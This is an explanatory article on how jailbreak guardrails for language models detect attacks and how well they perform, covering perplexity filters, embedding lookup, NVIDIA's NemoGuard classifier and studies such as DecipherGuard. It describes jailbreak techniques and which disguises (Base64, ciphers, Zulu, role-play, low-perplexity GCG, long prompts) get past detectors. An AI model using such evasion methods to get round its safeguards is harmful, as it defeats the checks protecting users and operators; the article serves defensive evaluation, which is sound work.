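# How language model guardrails detect jailbreaks, learn from past attacks and respond to them

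## What a guardrail is and how its detection is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small unit of text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with chemical weapons. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. This training leaves gaps that people can exploit with a jailbreak, which is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A guardrail is a component outside the main model that screens its inputs, its outputs or both, and can block them.

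Journalists often call any safety rule a guardrail, including the refusals that training builds into the model itself, as Kumari does in *Explained*, a Business Standard article of November 2026. Researchers tend to use the word more narrowly. In *SoK*, a survey of several dozen guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply it only to mechanisms outside the model that don't change its weights (the numbers that training sets). They count a jailbreak against a guarded system as successful only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model's response meets the attacker's harmful goal, so an attack that gets past the guardrail can still fail because the model refuses.

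Most jailbreak prompts have two parts, which *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the text that defeats the safeguard, and the payload is the harmful request. An exploit that works for many different payloads is a universal jailbreak. JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks in 2023, collected such exploits, with a blank where readers could put their own request. Reusing an exploit saves attackers effort, but it also makes the exploit easier for defenders to recognise.

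The exploits fall into several families. Some set up a role-play in which the usual rules supposedly do not apply. Others disguise the request through encodings, odd spellings or languages that received little coverage in safety training. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, spreads the attack over a conversation that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. Other attacks are generated automatically. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), for example, searches for a string of gibberish that makes a refusal less likely when it is attached to a harmful request.

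### Why a model that already refuses gets a second check

Operators use guardrails mainly because they can update them faster than the model itself. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a frontier model takes so much time and money that the safety training of deployed models often lags months or more behind the newest jailbreaks. An operator can change a guardrail within hours or days by adding a rule, moving a threshold or retraining a small classifier. Detectors also need such updates to stay accurate because attackers keep changing their methods, a problem called distribution shift.

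Many operators also use a guardrail because they rent their model from another company and cannot retrain it. A guardrail that handles only text works with any model, including one whose internals the operator cannot see.

A guardrail costs money, adds delay and sometimes blocks people who have done nothing wrong. It also does not replace other defences. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its classifiers as one layer alongside safety training, access controls and monitoring of past traffic.

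### The path of one prompt

OpenAI's Guardrails library is a package that developers wrap around their calls to a language model. OpenAI's *Quickstart* divides the library's checks into three stages. Preflight checks run before the model starts and can, for example, mask personal data. Input checks, including the jailbreak check, run in parallel with the model. Output checks examine the finished answer. Running the jailbreak check in parallel avoids much of the delay it would otherwise add, but the model also processes prompts that the check then blocks.

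When a check finds a violation, it triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire. By default this stops execution with an error, and the application shows the user a refusal instead of the answer. Developers can also suppress the error and handle the case themselves. Blocked messages should stay out of the stored conversation, because otherwise the application sends them back to the model with every later turn. If a check fails to run, for example because its settings name a model that does not exist, the library by default treats the prompt as clean and continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" and offers a strict mode that raises an error instead. The default seems wrong for a jailbreak check, because a fault in the guardrail leaves the model protected only by its own training.

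The last step is to log what happened. *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, shows the logs for two prompts to a company help bot. The first prompt asks for a plan to steal from a charity and ends in machine-generated gibberish. The input check blocks it, and the log lists one activated check and no language model calls. The second prompt asks what the bot can help with. It passes, and the log lists five steps, which start with the input check, include generating the answer, and end with a check on the output.

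Defenders also use logs to learn from past attacks, but OpenAI's guidance on what to keep conflicts. *Jailbreak Detection*, the reference page for the TypeScript edition of OpenAI's library, includes a field that returns the examined text for auditing. The overview page, *Guardrails*, tells developers to avoid keeping blocked content. A team that strictly followed the overview page's advice would have no attack texts to study.

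The British government's chatbot follows the same outline. According to its developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a language model checks each question for jailbreak attempts and returns pass or fail. Another model call then checks the chatbot's answer against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks.

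### Ways of recognising an attempt

The simplest guardrail is a list of fixed rules. An operator writes keywords or regular expressions (patterns that match text of a given shape), and the guardrail flags any text that matches one. Rules run fast, and anyone can see why a prompt set one off. They suit text with a fixed form, such as a phone number or a passage copied word for word from a public jailbreak. But Wang and colleagues note that an attack gets through if it doesn't match a listed pattern, and rewording it may be enough to avoid a match.

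Other guardrails look for text that is statistically odd. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. GCG's gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter caught every attack string the optimiser produced, but it also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. Attack strings that were also optimised for low perplexity could almost always pass the basic version of the filter. Google met similar limits when it defended its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection, where the attack sits in an email or other material the model retrieves. According to *Lessons from Defending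 Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the method worked extremely well on unreadable attack strings and poorly on readable ones. It can also wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity.

Production software still uses perplexity checks, and NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* documents two. The first measures the beginning and end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if the perplexity of either exceeds 1,845.65. It detects 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. But NVIDIA set that threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts, so if these are the same 50, the score of 49 follows from the choice of threshold and predicts little about new attacks. The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it picks out long, fluent text rather than gibberish. It detects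 31.19% of jailbreaks and flags 7.44% of harmless prompts. Many of those false alarms were long instructions of the kind developers write for their own bots. NVIDIA intends both checks for English only.

When attackers borrow from each other, a guardrail can compare a new prompt with stored attacks using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the prompt's embedding is close enough to that of a stored attack, the guardrail flags the prompt. This method can catch a reworded attack that would pass a keyword filter. It will probably miss an attack unlike any it has stored, and it may flag harmless text about jailbreaks. NVIDIA's library includes a detector that also uses embeddings, but it feeds them to a trained classifier.

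To train such a classifier, developers collect prompts, label each one as an attack or as harmless, and adjust a model's weights until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then scores new prompts, using what it learned from past attacks, which is stored in its weights. Wang and colleagues judge that classifiers generalise to new attacks better than rules do but need much more data and computing. Some classifiers take the main model's internal activity as input instead of the text, which requires access that users of a closed model do not have. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing one that can interrupt a harmful answer while the model is generating it.

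Finally, developers can use a general language model as a judge by describing in words what a jailbreak is and giving it the conversation. OpenAI's library includes such a check. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the Python edition reads up to ten turns of history by default, so that it can detect an escalation in which no single message looks like an attack. It returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 and flags the conversation if the score reaches the developer's threshold, which is 0.7 in the example configuration. OpenAI suggests 0.8 to 0.9 for services that get many edgy but harmless prompts, and closer to 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. The judge model writes the score itself, and scores from smaller models are noisier. Judges are also slow. OpenAI's check takes a median of about 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini, the default, and about 7.4 seconds with GPT-5, whereas NVIDIA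 measured an average of 115 milliseconds for its perplexity checks on a graphics processor.

### Manipulation and harmful content

OpenAI's jailbreak check looks for attempts to manipulate the model (the exploit). OpenAI uses a separate moderation check for harmful content (the payload). By design, the jailbreak check lets through a plain request for bomb-making instructions, but it should flag an attempt to override the system's instructions even if the request that follows is harmless.

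Content filters and manipulation detectors each catch some attacks that the other misses. An exploit that disguises its payload can get past a content filter and still be recognisable as manipulation. A new exploit may not be recognised as manipulation, but a content filter can still catch it if the payload is undisguised. Any harm is usually easy to see in the model's output, but checking outputs is a poor way to count jailbreaks, because models sometimes give harmful answers to people who used no trick. Piet and colleagues criticise response-based detectors for including such cases. A defender who treated those prompts as jailbreaks would train the next detector on mislabelled examples.

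The distinction also affects how to read claims about a product. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to sort requests by type of use, from prohibited to benign. They block the dangerous use that a jailbreak aims at, whatever trick the prompt uses. Their error rates are not comparable with those of a manipulation detector, because the two measure different things.

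### Error rates and the rarity of attacks

Two rates describe a detector's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. The share of attacks it does flag is its recall, which some guardrail papers report as the detection success rate. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

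F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output despite both the guardrail and the model's own training, so it measures the whole system. Kumari cites Anthropic's report that its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and responses, cut this rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. That result doesn't measure how often the classifiers wrongly flag harmless users' requests, so it needs a false positive rate beside it.

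How much a false positive rate matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless, and the detector misses 4% of the attacks.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 960 | 960 |
| Attacks missed | 40 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 999 | 9,990 |
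| Precision | about 49% | about 9% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. At 1%, the detector would flag about ten harmless prompts for each attack it catches, and a customer who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would be wrongly blocked about every other day. For nine in ten flags to be right, the rate would have to be roughly 0.01%. Piet and colleagues therefore require any detector meant for deployment to have an exceptionally low false positive rate.

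Benchmarks tend to hide the problem, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic presumably does. With r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the share of attacks among all prompts,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

If only b changed, so that half the test set were attacks, the detector in the right-hand column would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97.

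OpenAI's benchmark for its jailbreak check has this even split across a sample of 4,000 conversations. At a threshold that catches 90% of attacks, the default judge reaches a precision of 96.8%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. On the million prompts above, that rate would produce about 30,000 false flags and 900 correct ones, so about 3% of flags would be right. OpenAI also gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%. The default model scores 0.000 on this measure, which means that no threshold that strict catches any attacks. This is probably because more than 1% of the harmless conversations share the highest confidence score it gives. GPT-4.1, the larger model, scores 1.000. That result is hard to take at face value, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the harmless conversations, expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues, and three quarters of the attacks come from a single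 collection. Conversations with real users are more varied than either set.

Every missed attack counts equally in all these rates, though some do far more harm than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, published a first framework for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework scores each jailbreak from zero to three on the capability it unlocks, the scope of that capability, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy and to discover. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scores before then.

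Where a miss could do serious harm, an operator may accept many more false alarms. Anthropic calls the result a safety margin. Its classifiers pass only requests that look clearly safe, so they block some harmless work along with the dangerous kind. Anthropic made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

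## Comparing prompts with known attacks in NVIDIA's detector

The simplest store of threat patterns is a list of embeddings, one for each past attack. A neural network called an embedding model computes the embedding of each new prompt, and the guardrail looks for the closest entry on the list. Operators usually keep the list in a vector database, software built to find the nearest entries quickly.

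The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, each n numbers long,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the store holds a role-play exploit, A = (2, 2, 1), with a length of 3, and an attempt to override the system's instructions, B = (0, 3, 4), with a length of 5. The operator has set a threshold of 0.8. A user now sends a reworded version of A, and its embedding is (6, 3, 2), with a length of 7. Its similarity to A is

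(6 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (7 × 3) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

This exceeds the threshold, so the guardrail flags the prompt. The table adds two harmless prompts.

| New prompt | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded version of A | (6, 3, 2) | 0.95 | 0.49 | Flagged |
| Request for a recipe | (2, −1, 2) | 0.44 | 0.33 | Passed |
| Student's question about how A works | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.73 | Flagged |

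The student has done nothing wrong, but the question resembles the attack the student is asking about. A threshold of 0.9 would let the question through and still catch this rewording, but it would miss a looser rewording that scored 0.85.

### What embeddings gain and lose against string matching

Comparing prompts by their embeddings helps most with reworded attacks, which word lists easily miss. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) report in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that jailbreaks and harmless prompts use quite similar words and word sequences, but their embeddings differ more clearly.

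Encoded text is harder to match using embeddings. An embedding model learns mostly from ordinary language, so it may place an encoded request near other encoded strings and far from the same request in plain English. A string rule can at least flag characters typical of a common encoding. An operator who relies on embeddings would have to decode the text first, which works only for encodings they anticipated.

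Long prompts are harder to match with known attacks because one embedding represents the entire text. In the toy example, suppose nine tenths of a prompt resembles the recipe request and one tenth is attack A. If the embedding were the weighted average of the two, it would be (2, −0.7, 1.9), and its similarity to A would be only 0.53. Real embedding models combine text in more complicated ways, but a short harmful passage can still have little effect on the result. A string rule, by contrast, would find a listed phrase wherever it appeared. Embedding models also have a maximum input length, and two of the four that Galinkin and Sablotny tried accept only 512 tokens. An operator can embed a long prompt in pieces, but this takes more computing and creates more chances of a false alarm.

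Other detectors also flag harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged a median of about half the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. NVIDIA's detector was not among those tested. A store that also holds attack strategies and responses still produces some false positives. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which describes such a store, reports a false positive rate of 1.6% and attributes most of those errors to overcautious matching with stored entries.

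### Rebuff, an early store that added its own entries

In 2023, the security company Protect AI released Rebuff, an open-source tool meant to stop prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document overrides the developer's instructions to the model. Its documentation, *Rebuff*, describes four layers of defence, including heuristic rules that filter suspicious input, a separate language model that checks the prompt, and a vector database that compares the prompt with embeddings of earlier attacks.

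The fourth layer adds new entries to the database. Rebuff inserts a canary word into the developer's prompt template. This word should never appear in the model's answer, so if it does, the user has probably made the model reveal its instructions. Rebuff then stores the embedding of that user's input so that it can recognise similar attacks later.

This method labels new attacks without a human reviewer, and it should produce few false labels because a normal answer would rarely contain the canary word. But an attack has to succeed once before Rebuff can learn from it this way. The method also detects only attacks that leak the instructions. If a jailbreak made the model write malware, the answer probably wouldn't contain the canary word, so Rebuff wouldn't store the attack.

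Protect AI called Rebuff a prototype and warned that it could not give complete protection. The company no longer maintains it. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the code last changed in August 2024. According to AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, the last release was in January 2024 and the project was archived on 16 May 2025. The directory recommends several maintained alternatives, including NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails.

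### From lookup to a trained classifier

Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA wanted to know whether lookup in a vector database was the best use of embeddings. They combined three collections of prompts. The largest, which they call DAN after the "Do Anything Now" role-play jailbreaks, contains 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online and 15,140 harmless prompts. The second contains 126 jailbreaks they generated with garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The third, a public dataset called jackhhao, contains 666 jailbreaks and 640 harmless prompts. After removing duplicates, they had 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 harmless prompts. They used 80% for training and 20% for testing.

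They embedded the prompts with one model from Meta, one from Snowflake (a data company) and two from NVIDIA, called NV-Embed and NVE5. The embeddings ranged in length from 768 to 4,096 numbers. For lookup, they stored both jailbreaks and harmless prompts and found the one, three, five or ten entries closest to a new prompt. They then averaged those entries' scores, counting jailbreaks as positive and harmless prompts as negative. Measuring closeness by cosine similarity worked much better than using straight-line distance.

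They then trained three kinds of ordinary classifier on the same embeddings: neural networks, random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its numbers. Each tree is built from a random subset of the examples and of the numbers, and the forest combines their verdicts. The best forests had 100 trees, each up to 20 questions deep.

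Random forests gave the best results with three of the four embedding models, and a neural network did with NV-Embed. These are the scores on the test prompts:

| Detector and embedding model | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.92% | 21.9% |
| Random forest, Meta | 0.829 | 0.89% | 23.1% |
| Random forest, NVE5 | 0.824 | 0.86% | 23.8% |
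| Neural network, NV-Embed | 0.824 | 2.36% | 13.1% |
| Lookup of the closest entry, NV-Embed | 0.793 | 3.13% | 12.0% |
| Lookup of the ten closest entries, NV-Embed | 0.754 | 4.13% | 12.6% |

The F1 scores are close, but the two methods make different errors. Looking up the closest entry misses 12% of attacks, compared with 22% for the Snowflake forest, but it wrongly flags more than three times as many harmless prompts. If a service received a million prompts a day, including 1,000 attacks, the forest would catch about 780 attacks and wrongly flag about 9,200 harmless prompts. The lookup would catch about 880 attacks and wrongly flag about 31,300 harmless prompts. An operator who blocks every flagged prompt would probably prefer the forest.

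A trained classifier probably raises fewer false alarms than cosine similarity because it can learn which of the 768 numbers distinguish jailbreaks. Cosine similarity treats every number the same way, including those that mainly reflect a prompt's subject, so two prompts about chemistry may score as similar even if only one tries to manipulate the model.

With lookup, though, an operator can add a new attack to the list and detect close copies of it immediately, without training anything. Lookup may also need less labelled data. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector that uses stored prototypes (representative points for each kind of prompt) needed 65.9% to 75.0% fewer labelled examples than a classifier using the same embedding model. Galinkin and Sablotny point out that updating their forest also takes little computation,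 because retraining it leaves the much larger embedding model unchanged.

The Snowflake forest had an average F1 of 0.97 in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 0.83 on the test prompts. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Such a large gap is odd for random splits of the same data, and the lower score seems safer to rely on.

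### How the forest did on other collections

Galinkin and Sablotny compared their forests with existing detectors, including Meta's small classifier PromptGuard and GPT-3.5 Turbo with a detection prompt taken from Rebuff. They used two further collections. ToxicChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, including some jailbreaks and many prompts that are offensive but not jailbreaks. JailbreakHub contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar places.

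| Detector | ToxicChat: F1 | ToxicChat: false positives | ToxicChat: attacks missed | JailbreakHub: F1 | JailbreakHub: false positives | JailbreakHub: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Snowflake | 0.28 | 0.24% | 81.3% | 0.96 | 0.42% | 4.4% |
| Random forest, NVE5 | 0.33 | 4.6% | 29.7% | 0.62 | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| PromptGuard | 0.53 | 2.0% | 18.7% | 0.30 | 50.7% | 4.5% |
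| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 34.0% | 8.8% | 0.21 | 72.1% | 14.6% |

The Snowflake forest caught almost every attack in JailbreakHub but missed four in five in ToxicChat. Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the more realistic test, and they dispute some of ToxicChat's labels. The ToxicChat result is also based on few attacks. The paper mentions 226 jailbreaks in the full collection, but the error rates in its table fit a test with only 91, of which the forest missed 74. Mislabelled examples could explain some of those misses, but PromptGuard missed only 17 with the same labels.

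The JailbreakHub score is probably too high, because the training and test data seem to overlap. Galinkin and Sablotny credit both JailbreakHub and the DAN collection, their main source of training data, to the same work by Shen and colleagues. The model card for the released detector, NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, lists training data that differs somewhat from the paper's. One of its training sets has 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, exactly the counts that reproduce the JailbreakHub error rates and F1.

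The miss rate also fits this explanation. If the forest had trained on four fifths of the JailbreakHub attacks, caught all of those and missed 21.9% of the rest, it would have missed 4.4% overall, as the researchers found. The false positive rate fits less well, since the same reasoning gives about 0.2% and the reported rate is 0.42%. The 22% miss rate on the separate test prompts is therefore a better estimate for new attacks of a familiar kind, and the ToxicChat results suggest that the rate can be far higher for less familiar ones.

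The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo also contains an error. On the researchers' own test prompts, the paper reports that the model had an F1 of 0.24, a false positive rate of 3.1% and a false negative rate of 16.9%. These cannot all be right, because the F1 would be above 0.7 with so few false positives. If the F1 is correct, the model wrongly flagged about half of the harmless prompts, which would be consistent with its poor results on the other collections. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also old, so its scores are a poor guide to how current language models perform as judges.

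### What the two perplexity checks can notice

NeMo Guardrails offers its two perplexity checks alongside the random forest. Both compute perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a small language model by current standards. NVIDIA used examples of past attacks to set both thresholds, but neither check compares a prompt with stored attacks.

The prefix and suffix check can catch a short string of GCG gibberish in a long readable request, even if the perplexity of the whole prompt would not reveal it. The check examines only prompts of more than 20 words, and it does not detect role-play exploits written in normal prose.

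The length check can detect that kind of exploit because role-play jailbreaks often describe a long scenario with many rules. If length is counted in characters, a 2,000-character scenario with a perplexity of 20 scores 2,000/20 = 100, which exceeds the default threshold of 89.79. A 100-character question with the same perplexity scores 5. A 300-character prompt with a GCG string and a perplexity of 3,000 scores only 0.1, so the length check would pass it.

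NVIDIA set the length threshold at the average score of its jailbreak examples. A minority of very high scores pull that average far above the median of 47.32, which is why the default catches so few jailbreaks. Lowering the threshold to the median would catch half, but judging by NVIDIA's figures, it would also flag between 7% and 25% of harmless prompts. No threshold separates the two groups cleanly, because the highest score in the data, 3,418.62, belongs to a harmless prompt, and no jailbreak scores above 1,380.55.

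Operators can run the perplexity checks and the forest one after the other. According to a guide to the library hosted by Mintlify, the bot by default refuses and ends the conversation when a check detects a jailbreak. The developer can choose to receive an error instead. Because one flag is enough to trigger either response, each added check can catch more attacks but also adds false alarms. The length check would probably cause most of them. Without a graphics processor, the perplexity checks take about two seconds on average, which a user would notice.

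### The current version and an independent test

The released detector, NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, is a random forest that takes a Snowflake embedding of 768 numbers and returns a yes-or-no verdict with a score. NVIDIA's model card lists it as version 1.0. NVIDIA also distributes it as a container, a package that includes everything needed to run it. In September 2026, the catalogue page, NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, listed the container as version 1.10.1, with the same type of forest and the same embedding model. A June 2026 copy of the model card, NVIDIA's *nemoguard jailbreak detect*, still has the original F1 score and training sets, which suggests that NVIDIA has not retrained the forest on newer attacks.

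Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the detector while evaluating their own defence in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. It flagged 96.4% of the 1,405 DAN jailbreaks and 85.6% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set. They suspect that the DAN score is high because the detector's training data contained similar jailbreaks. Their description of the detector lists the DAN collection itself as part of that data, so the score mostly measures how well the detector recognises attacks it was trained on. NVIDIA's model card also lists a set called AdvBench with 520 entries, so the detector may have been trained on those prompts too.

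The detector did much worse on SafeGuard, a collection of prompt injections and harmless prompts. It flagged only 21.3% of the attacks and classified 45.2% of all prompts correctly. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute this to a lack of prompt injections in its training data. But they also describe its recall on this collection as high and its precision as low, which contradicts the low detection rate in their table, so the exact rate is uncertain. The two jailbreak collections contained no harmless prompts, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the detector would mistake ordinary prompts for jailbreaks.

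## What fixed guardrails miss

Most guardrails keep the rules or weights they had at release until someone updates them. Testers can find what these guardrails miss by changing only the form of harmful requests and counting how many are still blocked.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with LlamaGuard-8B, a Llama model that Meta trained further to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. They were working with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had replaced a menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model. Nobody could manipulate the old assistant into giving an unsafe answer because customers could only pick from listed options, but the new one accepts any text.

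The researchers took 100 unsafe prompts in plain English and disguised each one in three ways. One version used Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Another used Code Chameleon, which hides the request in program code, and the third used SmartGPT, which wraps it in a role-play template.

| Form of the request | Blocked by LlamaGuard-8B |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| SmartGPT | 50% |
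| Code Chameleon | 20% |
| Base64 | 12% |

Each row has only 100 prompts, so chance could move a figure by up to ten points. All three drops from the plain-English rate are larger than that, but the gap between Code Chameleon and Base64 is not. The test provides weaker evidence about whole families of attack, because it includes only one example of each. LlamaGuard also missed 28 of the undisguised requests, so disguise explains only part of its failures. The result led the team to build a guardrail that keeps learning after release.

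### What decoding repaired

The same group ran a larger test in *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They applied ten jailbreak techniques to each of 1,879 unsafe prompts from four public datasets, producing 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Five techniques use templates such as the DAN role-play, and two present the request as a programming task. The other three rewrite it in Base64, in a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places) or in Zulu.

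LlamaGuard blocked 81.64% of the plain prompts and 57.48% of the jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation service fell further, from 76.64% to 39.19%.

Most of the drop in LlamaGuard's block rate comes from the encoded and translated prompts. It blocked 2.55% of the Base64 prompts, 4.84% of the Caesar cipher prompts and 32.73% of the Zulu prompts. Each technique contributed the same number of prompts, so LlamaGuard must have blocked about 76% on average across the other seven, not far below its rate for plain requests.

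DecipherGuard tries to decode each prompt, then passes the result to LlamaGuard for classification. It tries Base64 first. If that fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, and if it is, the system sends it to Google's translation service. Otherwise, the system tries the possible cipher shifts until the detector recognises English.

The researchers also fine-tuned LlamaGuard on 940 jailbreak prompts using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

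W_new = W + A × B

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, changing all of it means training about 16.8 million numbers. With the study's settings, A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers. The whole run took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

The researchers tested each part separately to see what it contributed. They report a combined score, the square root of d × (1 − f), where d is the share of jailbreaks blocked and f is the false positive rate. Solving for f gives the last column of this table.

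| Version | Jailbreaks blocked | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

Decoding raised the detection rate by 18.58 percentage points without adding false alarms. If it changed nothing for the seven techniques that use neither encoding nor Zulu, the average for the other three rose from about 13% to about 75%. That is close to LlamaGuard's rate for plain requests. Decoding alone could hardly do much better, because it only turns a disguised request back into a plain one. It added about 38 milliseconds to a median time of 333 milliseconds, and nearly all of the increase came from decoding the cipher. The median probably leaves out the wait for Google's translation service, since most prompts in the test didn't need translation.

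Fine-tuning helped more, but the training examples used the same ten techniques as the test. The researchers also split the data by jailbreak prompt, so the same harmful request could appear in both training and test, disguised in different ways. The 94% therefore measures how well the system handles the kinds of attack it was trained on. Decoding also works only for the encodings and the language that the developers anticipated.

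The extra false alarms may come from the training examples, which were all labeled "unsafe". At the implied rates, a service that receives a million prompts a day, almost all of them harmless, would wrongly flag roughly 11,000 of them instead of 1,200. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions, so questions on sensitive subjects would probably cause more false alarms.

The study also included a perplexity filter, which blocked 28.67% of the jailbreaks. Its combined score implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, although the researchers had set its threshold to flag about 1% of a set of safe prompts.

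### Thirteen guardrails against nine attacks

Wang and colleagues compared thirteen versions of guardrails. In the main results, all of them protect the same small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three guardrails appear twice, once checking prompts and once checking answers together with their prompts.

One of the nine attacks used 1,000 jailbreaks that people had shared online, another used 315 harmful requests in Bengali, and others were automated methods such as GCG. DrAttack splits a request into less suspicious parts. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread the attack over several turns, and X-Teaming also uses other language models to plan the conversation and adapt it to the replies. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

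To measure usefulness, the researchers counted false positives on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. They also measured added delay and graphics memory use. For the ranking, they averaged five measures, each scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best): attack success, delay, memory use, false positives on OR-Bench, and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail.

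| Guardrail | Rank | Average attack success | Average share of attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – |
| PromptGuard | 1 | 16.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama Guard, on answers | 2 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 3 | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| WildGuard, on answers | 4 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| GradientCuff | 5 | 14.8% | 26.9% |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 6 | 14.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard, on prompts | 7 | 22.7% | 70.4% |
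| SelfDefend, direct version | 8 | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 9 | 23.9% | 95.8% |
| GradSafe | 10 | 22.4% | 64.0% |
| GuardReasoner, on answers | 11 | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 12 | 30.3% | 49.0% |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 13 | 13.5% | 28.0% |

PromptGuard came first in the average, even though it let through about 60% of the attacks, because it is a tiny classifier that needs almost no memory and adds little delay. GuardReasoner's prompt check left the fewest successful attacks but came last, because it uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The average gives memory the same weight as attack success, which few operators would do if the risk were serious.

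The last column also favours guardrails that check answers. For prompt checks, it counts every attack the check lets through, even if the model then refuses. For answer checks, the published figures count only harmful answers that get through, so they equal the attack success rate. If the ranking used only attack success and false positives, GuardReasoner's answer check would rise from eleventh place to first and PromptGuard would be third.

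Llama-3 refused most attacks without a guardrail, and even the best guardrail stopped less than half of the rest. Llama Guard's prompt check flagged about 30% of attacks but lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point, presumably because most of the attacks it flagged would have failed anyway. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and compares the answers, did worse than no guardrail. Attacks on Vicuna-13B, an older model with weaker safety training, succeeded far more often in almost every category.

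Several of the more secure guardrails often blocked harmless requests. GradientCuff flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions, and the direct version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it checked only the prompt and less than 5% when it also checked the answer. But checking the answer takes longer, because the model has to finish writing first. A prompt check can save time by blocking an attack before the model starts.

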